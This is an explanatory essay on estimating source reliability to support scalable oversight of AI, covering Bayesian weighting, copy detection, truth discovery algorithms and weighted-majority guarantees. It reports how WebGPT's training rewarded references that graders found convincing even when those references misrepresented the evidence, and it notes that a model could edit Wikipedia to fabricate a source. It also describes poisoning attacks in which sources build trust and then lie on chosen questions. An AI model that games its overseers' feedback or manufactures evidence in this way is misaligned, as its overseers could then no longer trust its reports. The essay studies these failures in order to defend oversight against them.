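# Source reliability estimation as a foundation for scalable oversight

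## What source reliability is and why oversight depends on it

Source reliability estimation means judging how much to believe a claim based on who or what made it. Juries do this with witnesses, as historians do with chronicles. It matters for AI safety because people now ask AI systems questions whose answers they cannot check, and must judge those answers mostly by the documents, experts and other models that the systems cite as support.

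An official must decide whether a food additive is safe at the permitted dose, but she is not a toxicologist. She asks two AI systems. One says the additive is safe and cites a review by a national food agency. The other says it damages the liver and cites reports from two small laboratories. Both systems quote their documents accurately, but the documents contradict each other. Reading them in full would not help her much, because she can't tell a good liver study from a bad one. She can still ask how often the agency and the laboratories have been right before, who funds them, and whether the second laboratory did its own work or relied on the first one's.

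The agency and the laboratories are *sources*, meaning anyone or anything that makes a claim, such as a person, publisher, website, database or model. A source's *reliability* is the probability that its claim is true, for a given kind of question, so an agency may be reliable on toxicity and unreliable on food prices. *Credibility* is how reliable a source looks to a reader or a model, which can differ from how reliable it is. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), the standard philosophical treatment of a novice who faces two rival experts, makes the same distinction between people who have expertise and people who only have a reputation for it. A source's *track record* is its past claims together with what people know about whether they were true. *Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from and who passed it on.

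The official's predicament is a small example of the problem studied in *scalable oversight*, the search for ways a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable AI system. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested two such methods in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using large language models (LLMs) in all the roles. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a *judge*, who may be a person or a model, decides between them. In *consultancy*, a single system argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong, and the judge questions the system. In real cases, much of the evidence would arrive through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a model answers a question using documents found by a search.

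### How much a report is worth

Let X be the claim that the additive is safe, and suppose the official starts with even odds on it. By Bayes' rule, a report multiplies her odds by a likelihood ratio: the probability of getting that report if X is true, divided by the probability of getting it if X is false. A source that is right with probability r, whichever way the truth lies, reports X with probability r when X is true and 1 − r when X is false. So

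new odds on X = old odds × r / (1 − r)

when the source reports X, and the old odds divided by the same quantity when it reports the opposite.

If the agency has a reliability of 0.8, its report multiplies the odds on X by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If each laboratory has a reliability of 0.6 and the two work independently, each of their reports divides the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, the final odds on X are 4/2.25, or about 1.78 to 1, which is a probability of 0.64. A simple headcount would have been two to one against the additive.

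| Reports before the official | Odds on X | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
| Agency alone (0.8) for X | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Agency for, two independent laboratories (0.6) against | 1.78 | 0.64 |
| Agency for, four independent laboratories against | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Agency for, four laboratories against that all copied one report | 2.67 | 0.73 |

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote. Each source gets the weight ln(r/(1 − r)), its *log-odds weight*, and the side with the greater total wins. The agency's weight is 1.39 and each laboratory's is 0.41, so it takes four laboratories in agreement to outvote the agency. A source with a reliability of 0.5 has a ratio of 1 and therefore a weight of zero. Its reports are equally likely whether X is true or false, so even a hundred of them would leave the odds unchanged.

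This rule is optimal when sources err independently, the prior odds are even and the reliabilities are known. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the proof to Nitzan and Paroush in 1982. They regard only independence as truly restrictive. Uneven prior odds are easy to correct for, since one can estimate them from data. They also show that the chance of a wrong verdict falls roughly exponentially with the sum, over all sources, of (r − ½) times the source's weight. The agency adds 0.42 to this sum and a laboratory adds 0.04, so about ten laboratories contribute as much as one agency. Four were enough to outvote it above only because all four agreed, which sources at 0.6 don't often do. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the same weights for combining the yes/no answers of several AI models, and finds that a simple majority vote is optimal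 when the models are equally accurate.

### Copies

A careless judge can go wrong on the last row of the table, because her documents may look the same whether four laboratories each ran their own study or three of them restated the fourth's result. The additive is more likely harmful than safe in the first case, but probably safe in the second.

Goldman gives the general proof. When source A has already asserted a claim and source B agrees, B's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a further ratio: the probability that B agrees with A when the claim is true, divided by the probability that B agrees with A when it is false. A blind follower always agrees, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if B follows A only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, as long as B does so just as often when A is wrong. B's agreement adds weight only if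 B is less likely to agree when A is wrong, either because B reached the belief by a separate route or because B examined A's reasons and could have rejected them. Coady disputes this in *When experts disagree*, arguing that Goldman's principle of non-independence is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, the result for pure copies seems hard to dispute, because anyone who has the original could have predicted every copy.

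Sources can also be dependent without copying anyone, because they share an origin or a way of thinking. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which equates to 2.18 effective votes under a standard formula from survey statistics, k/(1 + (k − 1) × correlation) for k voters. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0 percent, against 71.8 percent for its best single member. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges would have been practically certain to be right. Re-weighting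 the judges closed at most 11 percent of the accuracy gap, even using the correct answers. Log-odds weights computed separately for each source do not correct for this dependence, however accurate they are.

### Error, bias and lying

A single reliability figure describes a source that errs at random, but it describes a biased source badly. For example, a laboratory might report "safe" for 95 percent of safe additives and also for 70 percent of harmful ones. If half of all additives are safe, it is right 62.5 percent of the time, but its two reports differ greatly in strength as evidence. "Safe" multiplies the odds on safety by only 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, while "harmful" multiplies the odds on harm by 0.30/0.05, or 6. Someone who knows the bias can correct for it by giving most weight to the reports that go against it. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies that shows how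 one-sided published conclusions can be. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Companies may have sponsored better drugs, so the gap alone doesn't measure bias.

A source that always lies is as useful as one that never does, provided the judge knows it lies. At r = 0.1 the log-odds weight is −2.2, the negative of the weight at 0.9, so the judge believes the opposite of what the source claims. This does not work against an *adversarial source*, one that chooses its claims in order to mislead, because it can start telling the truth once the judge starts inverting its reports. Suppose the source tells the truth with probability s and the judge believes it with probability q. She is then right with probability sq + (1 − s)(1 − q). If s is one half, this equals one half whatever q is.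 At any other s, she can do better than chance by always believing the source or always inverting its reports, so a clever adversary chooses one half, where its log-odds weight is zero.

Economists study this as cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot verify. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state that when the two parties' interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium leaves both no better off than "babbling", in which messages have no connection to the truth, but that a fully truthful equilibrium exists when their interests coincide. Most sources, and presumably most AI systems, fall between these cases. The result also assumes that the judge understands the game. A judge who keeps using an old reliability figure for a source that has turned hostile does worse than if she had learned nothing, because she moves in the direction the source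 wants. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models sources that build trust with accurate information and, in some situations, gain by exploiting that trust.

### Where the numbers come from

In practice, the official isn't given the figures 0.8 and 0.6. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use instead: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of the five. He argues that novices can use them even without the subject knowledge that grading past answers seems to require, because a claim can be beyond a layperson at one time and obvious to her at another. In 2001 only an astronomer could tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will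 know. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such events therefore gives novices evidence of reliability that they can check themselves.

A track record gives only an estimate of reliability. Berend and Kontorovich consider a judge who has seen each source answer a few past questions, and prove that no rule for using those scores is best for every set of reliabilities the sources might have. Short records cause the most trouble. A source with one correct answer out of one has an estimated reliability of 1, so the log-odds formula gives it infinite weight. For such cases they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated reliability minus one half. This prevents one lucky guess from deciding the judge's answer, but it also prevents her from taking full advantage of a single outstanding expert. With long records, the log-odds formula becomes safe to use again. Where no answer key exists,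 truth discovery algorithms estimate reliability from patterns of agreement among the sources.

### The argument for a foundation

The claim that oversight rests on reliability estimation goes by steps:

1. The overseer of a sufficiently capable system cannot check its answer directly, for lack of skill, time or access.
2. She must therefore rely on reports, whether from documents, experts, other models or the system itself.
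3. Reports conflict and differ in reliability, so her verdict depends on how she weights them.
4. Errors in the weights therefore become errors of oversight.

An overseer who counts her sources equally instead of judging them has still assigned weights, and those weights are correct only if the sources are equally reliable and independent. Bad weights do more harm to oversight when her verdicts train the system. Suppose the official mistakes four copies of one source for four separate studies, and her approval serves as the reward. The system is then rewarded for finding the copies, and further training of this kind would teach it to collect sources that repeat one another.

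OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and write answers with references. Contractors then compared the answers. Judging factual accuracy from scratch was too hard, so Nakano and colleagues did not require them to do independent research. The contractors rated how trustworthy the references were and marked whether each claim was "supported", meaning that a reliable reference backed it or that it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues expected this to make the feedback more accurate and more consistent, and easier for readers to follow up. It also meant that contractors judged whether a claim had a good source rather than whether it was true.

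Nakano and colleagues called references "far from a panacea". Their procedure rewarded a model for picking references that contractors would find convincing, even if those references gave an unfair picture of the evidence. They expected this problem to worsen with more capable models and proposed debate as a remedy, with models trained to find evidence on both sides. When OpenAI announced the system, it also predicted that citing sources would eventually not be enough, and listed "What makes a source reliable?" among the questions it had found difficult. Training used only the contractors' final verdict on which answer was better, so little of their care over sources seems to have reached the model. The model outperformed plain GPT-3 on questions built around popular misconceptions, but it sometimes quoted very poor sources, and it told one questioner that the power of thought can make a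 wish come true. Nakano and colleagues also noted that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to manufacture a respectable reference. They rated that risk as very low for their own model, which could only search and follow links.

### Checking content instead

The rival view is that oversight doesn't depend on source reliability if the overseer can check enough of the answer itself. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) develops this view using interactive proofs from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful and possibly dishonest prover. The overseer picks checks, the model supplies the details she requests, and each passed check adds evidence. She accepts the claim only when the evidence crosses a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects it at the first failed check. Given limits on how often a false claim can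 pass each check and how often she makes mistakes, the probability that she ever accepts a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever strategy the model uses. The calculation doesn't include the model's reputation, so the guarantee applies even to a model known to lie.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that every application must supply and justify its own bounds. One of their examples is an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule contains a conflict. If the schedule has J requirements and she checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J. Some mathematical tests catch errors far more often. A wrong matrix product passes Freivalds' randomised test at most half the time, so it passes five independent runs with probability at most 1 in 32. But each additional check is another chance for a true claim to fail through human error. Someone who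 carries out each check correctly 95 percent of the time would complete five without a mistake only 77 percent of the time. In simulations that used models in place of people, Zhang and colleagues found mixed results on whether the accepted answers were more accurate.

For schedules, proofs and a good deal of software, this looks like the better approach. It is much less clear how the official could use it. She has no random spot check that would fail with a known probability if the additive harms the liver. She could check a laboratory's arithmetic, but she would still have to decide whether to believe the measurements it reports. Even the conference organiser checks the schedule against fixed records of speakers and rooms, and assumes those records are correct. The same assumption appears in debate experiments. In one group of tasks that Kenton and colleagues used, the debaters could read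 an article that the judge could not, and a tool checked that each quoted passage appeared in it. Nobody had to judge whether the article itself was true, because it defined the right answer.

A defender of content checking can reply that reliability estimates also depend on checks, since a track record is just a list of past claims that somebody has checked.

### Can an outsider judge reliability at all?

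An opposite objection grants that novices must rely on others but doubts that they can rate them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, says that novices can choose between experts by assessing either the issue or the people, and that philosophers since Goldman have preferred the second because the first takes expertise. Levy argues that the second takes expertise too. Goldman had allowed that an expert who rebuts every point, and whose own points go unanswered, gives a listener some indirect evidence of superior knowledge. Levy replies that a well-prepared industry advocate will produce the same impression, and will outshine any genuine expert who is not also a skilled debater. The same worry applies to language models, which are fluent on nearly everything.

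Levy finds agreement among experts little more useful. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the experts are suitably independent, and scientists often rely on one another for good reasons. Telling healthy reliance from herding takes detailed knowledge of the field, which is why people who reject climate science can accept that a consensus exists but dismiss it as groupthink. Levy concludes that Goldman's criteria let people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but do little for someone who starts out trusting the wrong people.

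Goldman's eclipse example seems the best answer to this, at least where outcomes become public and clear. But many questions that matter to an overseer take a long time to settle. An additive's long-run effects, for example, may not appear for decades, and the laboratory may have closed by then.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a browser tool that would rate public figures and organisations on their past statements. AI models would collect the statements and check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against events, and promises against what the person did. A user could see, for example, that someone is dependable on one topic but habitually overpromises on another. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, and considers the tool more or less feasible already. It suggests handling vague claims by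 averaging over their plausible readings. People could also protect their scores by saying only dull things or by deleting statements that have aged badly, so the tool would have to track interesting claims and deletions as well. Forethought expects the harder problems to be social, since low-rated sources would have an incentive to discredit the ratings or set up rival ones, and some might sue.

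Its companion proposal, provenance tracing, would use software to break documents into single claims, follow each claim's citations back to the original data, and compute reliability scores along the way. The software would also look for circular citations and for groups of authors who cite one another to inflate their standing. In the case of the additive and the four laboratories, it might show the official whether she had four studies or one. AI answers without sources would count as weak sources, which would give developers a reason to build systems that show where their claims come from. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but warns that AI models would also do the tracing, and that their mistakes could accumulate from step to step.

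## Theory: estimating reliability from agreement between sources

Goldman's novice can check an astronomer's record by seeing whether predicted eclipses occur. Overseers often have no such check, and may have thousands of claims from the same few dozen sources without knowing whether any of the claims are true. Truth discovery algorithms can still estimate reliability from such a collection. They take the majority answer to each question as provisionally true, score each source by how often it agrees with these answers, recount the votes with more weight on high-scoring sources, and repeat the scoring and voting until the answers stop changing. The retrieval system RA-RAG, discussed later, also uses this procedure.

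*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) expresses the idea as two rules: sources that often give true information are reliable, and information that reliable sources support is probably true. Applying either rule requires the result of the other, so the procedure has to start from a guess, which in most methods is that all sources are equally reliable.

### Six questions and five sources

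Suppose the correct answer to each of six questions is yes. Sources A, B and C are honest, and each makes one mistake, on a different question. Sources D and E are copies of each other and answer no to every question.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Majority vote | After one re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
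| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 4, 5 and 6 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Agreement with the vote | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | | |

The vote gets only questions 4 to 6 right, but it agrees with each honest source on four questions and with each copy on three. Using these scores as reliabilities gives each honest source a log-odds weight of ln(4/2) = 0.69 and each copy a weight of ln(3/3) = 0. On question 1, B and C now outweigh A by 1.39 to 0.69. Two honest sources likewise outweigh the third on questions 2 and 3, so all six answers come out right. Against these new answers, each honest source scores 5 out of 6 and each copy scores 0, which makes the copies' weights negative. Their "no" then counts as evidence for yes, and the answers no longer change.

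A score of 0 gives a weight of minus infinity. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2013) keep every estimate slightly away from 0 and 1, because an estimate that reaches either value can no longer change.

With two more copies, F and G, "no" wins questions 1 to 3 by five votes to two and questions 4 to 6 by four to three, so the vote is wrong on all six. Each copy agrees with the vote on all six questions, while each honest source agrees on only one. At the next count, the copies get very large weights and the honest sources get negative ones, so a "yes" from an honest source counts as evidence for "no". Further rounds produce the same six wrong answers.

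### The Dawid-Skene model

The statistical version of this loop predates the web. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimate how often the people who record patients' details get them wrong when the true details are unknown. They assume each observer has fixed error rates and look for the rates that make the recorded answers most probable.

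In the simplest form, which Gao and Zhou analyse, each source i has a single reliability rᵢ. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if source i answers yes to question j and 0 if it answers no. The algorithm doesn't commit to a provisional answer for each question but carries a probability yⱼ that the true answer is yes. It then alternates between two steps. The maximisation step scores each source over the m questions, giving partial credit where the answer is uncertain:

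rᵢ = (1/m) × Σⱼ [ xᵢⱼ yⱼ + (1 − xᵢⱼ)(1 − yⱼ) ]

The expectation step recomputes the probabilities from the new reliabilities:

ln( yⱼ / (1 − yⱼ) ) = Σᵢ ± ln( rᵢ / (1 − rᵢ) )

with a plus sign for each source that says yes and a minus sign for each that says no. This is the weighted vote of the previous section, with estimated reliabilities in place of known ones.

The fuller model has two rates per source: sᵢ, the probability that it says yes when the truth is yes, and tᵢ, the probability that it says no when the truth is no. It also estimates p, the share of questions whose true answer is yes. A "yes" from source i then multiplies the odds on yes by sᵢ/(1 − tᵢ), a "no" multiplies them by (1 − sᵢ)/tᵢ, and the starting odds are p/(1 − p). The updates are

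sᵢ = Σⱼ yⱼ xᵢⱼ / Σⱼ yⱼ

tᵢ = Σⱼ (1 − yⱼ)(1 − xᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ (1 − yⱼ)

and p is the average of the yⱼ. This version can handle the biased laboratory from the previous section, whose rates are s = 0.95 and t = 0.30 if "yes" means "safe". For questions with k possible answers, each source gets a k-by-k table of such rates, which statisticians call a confusion matrix.

Each round of the two steps either raises the probability of the recorded answers under the model or leaves it unchanged. But the procedure can stop at a local maximum, and which one it reaches depends on the starting guess.

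### What agreement reveals, and what it can't

It may seem odd that agreement alone can yield a reliability figure at all. Suppose sources 1 and 2 err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is g₁₂ = r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), which rearranges to

2g₁₂ − 1 = (2r₁ − 1)(2r₂ − 1)

One such equation can't separate two reliabilities, but a third source brings two more equations, and together they give

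(2r₁ − 1)² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1) / (2g₂₃ − 1)

Say sources 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of questions, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent. Then (2r₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2r₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. Source 1 is therefore right either 90 or 10 percent of the time. In the first case, sources 2 and 3 have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and in the second they have 0.2 and 0.3.

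Both solutions fit the data equally well, and the same would be true for any set of reports. If we replace every true answer with its opposite and every r with 1 − r, the model assigns the reports exactly the same probability. We therefore can't tell from the reports alone whether the three sources are fairly honest or lie fairly consistently. Gao and Zhou choose between the two solutions by assuming that the sources' average reliability is above one half. We can't test that assumption by collecting more answers from the same sources, but we could test it with a few questions whose answers we already know.

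The five sources in the worked example have an average reliability of one half (15 correct answers out of 30), so this rule could not have chosen between the true solution and its mirror image. The loop found the truth only because the opening vote happened to agree slightly more with the honest sources than with the copies. With seven sources, the average is 36 percent and the result is the mirror image.

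The calculation also depends on sources making errors independently. Two copies of the same source always agree, but independent sources are certain to agree only if both are always right or both are always wrong. The model therefore has to rate the copies as either always right or always wrong, and the more copies there are, the more likely it is to rate them as always right.

Sources must also answer enough of the same questions. If one group of sources covers chemistry and another covers history, with no question in common, each group has its own pair of mirror solutions, and one group's answers don't help choose between the other group's solutions. Sources with only one or two claims are hard to rate.

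*Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses agreement between sources to find a good starting point for Dawid and Skene's algorithm. The method divides the sources into three groups, estimates each group's average error rates from the correlations between the groups' answers, and uses those averages to estimate the individual rates. One round of the algorithm's two steps then comes close to the best accuracy any method could guarantee. The proof assumes that each group is, on average, more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one, though individual sources can be much worse than that.

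### How well it works when the model is right

Gao and Zhou prove that if the assumptions hold, and there are many sources and far more questions than sources, a source's reliability can be estimated about as precisely without an answer key as with one. For a source with a reliability of 0.8, grading 100 answers would give a standard error of 4 percentage points.

The method can also find a few experts among many guessers. If 100 of 10,000 sources are always right and the rest answer by coin toss, the experts raise the expected number of correct votes only 50 above half. That is about one standard deviation of the guessers' noise, so a majority vote is wrong about 16 percent of the time. The Dawid-Skene estimate can learn which sources agree with one another more often than chance, and its error in such cases shrinks exponentially as the number of sources grows. However, the proof requires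 the number of questions to exceed the square of the number of sources, times a logarithm. For 10,000 sources that means over two billion questions, although fewer may be enough in practice.

Gao and Zhou also describe a case where plain voting is better, which seems more troubling for oversight. Half the sources are right 80 percent of the time on a common type of question and guess on a rare type, while the other half do the reverse. Dawid-Skene gives each source a single reliability figure, estimated mostly from the common questions. It therefore gives most of the weight to the sources that are good at those, even on the rare questions, where they are guessing. Majority voting doesn't have this problem, and its error falls exponentially with the number of sources. An overseer's hardest questions may well be of the rare type. Li and colleagues describe methods that split a source into several,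 one per topic or attribute, but this leaves fewer answers for estimating the reliability of each part.

### TruthFinder, Investment and the Latent Truth Model

Unlike yes/no questions, questions put to web data can get many different answers. Some are nearly the same, and sometimes more than one is correct. TruthFinder (Yin, Han and Yu, 2008) deals with near-agreement. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) describes its calculation. A source's trust T is the average confidence in its claims, and a claim's initial score is the sum of −ln(1 − T) over the sources that make it. TruthFinder then adds part of the score of each similar claim, so a site listing two of a book's three authors lends some support to a site listing all three. A final formula turns the score into a confidence between 0 and 1.

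In TruthFinder, a source with T = 0.5 still adds 0.69 to a claim's score, whereas its log-odds weight would be zero, so a claim can score highly just because many guessers make it. This happens in the five-source example, where TruthFinder never gets more than three of the six answers right with the settings that Waguih and Berti-Équille chose and no similarity between yes and no. An honest source would need more than twice a copy's weight to correct the other three, and the weights never differ by that much.

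In Pasternack and Roth's Investment method (2010), each source divides its trust equally among its claims. A claim's vote is the total trust invested in it raised to the power 1.2, and its sources split that vote in proportion to what they invested. Doubling the trust invested in a claim multiplies its vote by about 2.3, so sources get back more trust per unit invested in popular claims. In the five-source example, this shifts trust toward the honest sources, but slowly. After one round an honest source has just over 1 percent more trust than a copy, and it takes many rounds to overturn the three wrong answers.

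The Latent Truth Model (Zhao and colleagues, 2012) allows a question to have several correct answers, such as the names of a book's authors. One bookseller may always list only the first author, while another may list every author along with some people who had no part in the book. The model therefore keeps separate rates for omissions and false additions, much as Dawid and Skene do for yes/no answers. It estimates these rates by repeated random sampling, and Waguih and Berti-Équille needed over a hundred runs to get steady averages.

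These methods assume a clean table of claims. In *Evidence-based Trustworthiness* (Zhang, Ives and Roth, 2019), software extracts the claims from text and sometimes misreads it. The paper's models allow for these errors while jointly estimating the trustworthiness of the sources and the credibility of the claims.

### Detecting copies by their shared mistakes

Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava proposed in 2009 that an algorithm should look for copying between sources while it estimates the truth. Identical mistakes suggest a common origin, because independent sources usually make different mistakes. Shared correct answers reveal little about copying, since independent sources also agree when they are right.

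A shared mistake can be strong evidence of copying. Suppose two sources are each right 80 percent of the time, each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80 percent of its answers. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.004, while for a copier and its original the probability is about 0.161. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, one shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and one disagreement divides them by 5. The algorithm then reduces the weight of the suspected copier's vote. If copying looks certain, the copier keeps a fifth of its vote, because a fifth of its answers are its own.

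Yes/no questions have only one wrong answer, so the factor for a shared mistake drops from 40 to 4.2. Li and colleagues point out that the method also stops working when sources copy from a good source, because there are few mistakes to share. The four laboratories in the previous section could all have restated one careful study, and we couldn't tell from their answers.

The more serious weakness is that the algorithm identifies mistakes by comparing answers with its current estimate of the truth. In the seven-source example, the first vote is wrong on all six questions. Measured against that vote, honest sources A and B share four "mistakes" and disagree twice, which multiplies the odds that one copied the other by about 12. Any two of the real copies share six "correct" answers, which multiplies their odds by only 3. The algorithm therefore finds stronger evidence of copying between the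 honest sources than between the copies, and discounts the honest sources' votes more.

Copying can also run through a chain of sources, or several sources can draw on one original that is missing from the data. Dong and others later tried to trace these patterns. Detecting copying is also slow, because the algorithm has to compare every pair of sources. In Waguih and Berti-Équille's tests with 10,000 sources, copy-detecting methods took about an hour and a half, while most of the others took under 16 seconds. The copy-detecting methods could not finish on a set of biographical claims from 771,132 sources.

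### The 2014 comparison

Those timings come from a larger study in which Waguih and Berti-Équille rewrote twelve truth discovery algorithms in one programming framework and ran them on the same data. Real data sets rarely come with complete answer keys, so they generated 9,120 artificial data sets and set the correct answers themselves. Each had 50 sources and 1,000 questions. Across the data sets, they varied how many questions a source covered, how truthful the sources were, and how many different answers each question had, from 2 to 20.

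When most sources were truthful, nearly every method had a precision close to 1, meaning that almost all the claims it marked as true were true. When 80 percent of the sources always gave false answers and 20 percent were always right, most methods had a precision between 0.1 and 0.4 if there were few competing answers per question, which is worse than guessing. Copy detection did especially badly. Several methods improved as the number of competing answers rose, because the false answers then scattered while the true ones still agreed. An adversary could prevent this improvement by having all the false sources give the same answer, but the artificial data did not test such deliberate coordination.

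In another setting, the sources ranged from one that was always wrong to one that was always right. No method was reliable, and precision stayed near zero no matter how much the sources overlapped. Waguih and Berti-Équille called this bad news because web sources may well have a similar range of accuracy.

The researchers also tested the algorithms on real claims about books, flights, weather, city populations and people's lives. The best method for each data set beat majority voting by an average of only 0.03 in precision. The largest gain was on flight times and gates, where precision rose from 0.82 to 0.91. These gains may be overstated, because the researchers tuned the settings on the book data and picked the best method for each data set afterwards. The answer keys were also imperfect. The one for weather was the website AccuWeather, which can itself be wrong.

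Most of the tests on real data were also fairly easy for majority voting. Li and colleagues cite a harder task, in which 18 automatic systems extracted facts from text and only one or two of them found 62 percent of the true answers. On that task, an iterative method that starts from the majority answer will often start from a wrong one.

### Attacks by sources that know the method

An attacker who knows how the loop works has no reason to lie all the time. Suppose a source answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and lies on the five that matter to its owner. Its overall record does not look suspicious, and its estimated reliability is about 0.95. This gives it a log-odds weight of 2.94, enough to outvote two honest sources with reliabilities of 0.8, whose weights add up to 2.77.

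Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods for combining the answers of online workers who do small paid tasks. When attackers always gave the wrong answer, Dawid-Skene performed well until they made up roughly 40 to 50 percent of the workers. Its accuracy then fell to around zero, as expected from the mirror-image solution. When attackers lied only on chosen questions, Dawid-Skene's overall accuracy stayed high, partly because the attackers answered the other questions correctly, but it was among the most vulnerable methods on the questions under attack. A neural network with no explicit reliability score for each worker resisted these attacks much better. So did a form of majority voting that penalises workers on disputed questions.

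*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack designed specifically against Dawid-Skene. It assumes that the attacker can see the honest workers' answers. The false workers agree with the honest ones on questions where the result would be hard to overturn, which raises their estimated reliability. They then use the extra weight this gives their answers to change the result on questions where the vote is close. On a set of judgements about whether smiles in photographs were genuine, the attack changed nearly half of the final answers when 27 percent of the workers were false. Two false workers alongside 64 honest ones could change more than a tenth. The algorithm rated the attackers as highly reliable, while workers who simply contradicted the consensus got low ratings and had little effect.

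Miao and colleagues counted how many results the attack changed rather than how many it made wrong, and Tahmasebian and colleagues object that some of the changes may have corrected earlier errors. The number of answers per question also matters a lot. The smile data had about eight per question. On a set of tweets with 20 per question, the same attack changed only around 2 percent of the results. Tahmasebian and colleagues also found that more answers per question made attacks harder.

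Attackers may not need full knowledge of the honest answers or the aggregation method. *Attack under Disguise* reports that its method still works, though less effectively, when the attacker sees the honest answers to only some of the questions. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* describes attackers who don't know the system's aggregation method and plan their attacks against a substitute. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recounts an attack on a TruthFinder system in which false participants learned by trial and error, using only their own observations and the system's published results.

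Numerical answers are vulnerable too. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked methods that average the sources' figures and give more weight to sources close to the average. They substantially increased the error by controlling 10 percent of the workers. They also tested two defences. One splits the workers on each question into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages, so that a few corrupted groups can't change the result much. The other estimates how strongly each worker influences the result and removes the suspicious ones. Both reduced the damage considerably in their experiments, but Tahmasebian and colleagues had considered it an open question whether any such system could have a measurable guarantee.

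## Theory: guarantees when some sources are hostile

Truth discovery can fail against a colluding majority because the algorithm never sees a correct answer. An overseer who learns the correct answers, even if only after acting, can do far better. Computer scientists have proved guarantees for this case that assume nothing about the sources' honesty and hold even if nearly all the sources collude and know the overseer's method.

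### Weighted majority

The simplest guarantees concern a problem called *prediction with expert advice*. In each round, N sources answer a yes/no question, the overseer gives her own answer, and then she learns the truth. *Learning from Experts* (Charikar, 2013), a set of Princeton lecture notes, gives the example of someone who asks several analysts each morning whether a stock will rise or fall that day. The notes assume nothing about the stock or how the analysts' predictions relate to it. If every analyst is useless, nobody who relies on them can do well, so the aim is to make few mistakes compared with the best analyst, without knowing in advance who that is.

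The weighted majority algorithm has four steps:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. Add up the weights behind each answer and choose the answer with the larger total.
3. When the truth comes out, halve the weight of every source that was wrong, and leave the other weights alone.
4. Go back to step 2 for the next question.

In the previous section's example with seven sources, truth discovery got all six questions wrong. The true answer was always yes, honest sources A, B and C made one mistake each, and the four copies D to G always said no. Weighted majority also starts badly on these questions, but it recovers:

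| Question | Weight behind "yes" | Weight behind "no" | Overseer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | no (wrong) |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | no (wrong) |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | no (wrong) |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.125 | yes |

The copies lose half their weight every time, so their number soon stops mattering.

If the best source makes m mistakes, the overseer makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ N). The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N. Whenever the overseer is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M mistakes the total is at most N(3/4)^M. The best source has lost half its weight m times and still has (1/2)^m, which can't exceed the total. So

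(1/2)^m ≤ N(3/4)^M

and taking logarithms gives M ≤ (m + log₂ N)/log₂(4/3), where 1/log₂(4/3) is about 2.41.

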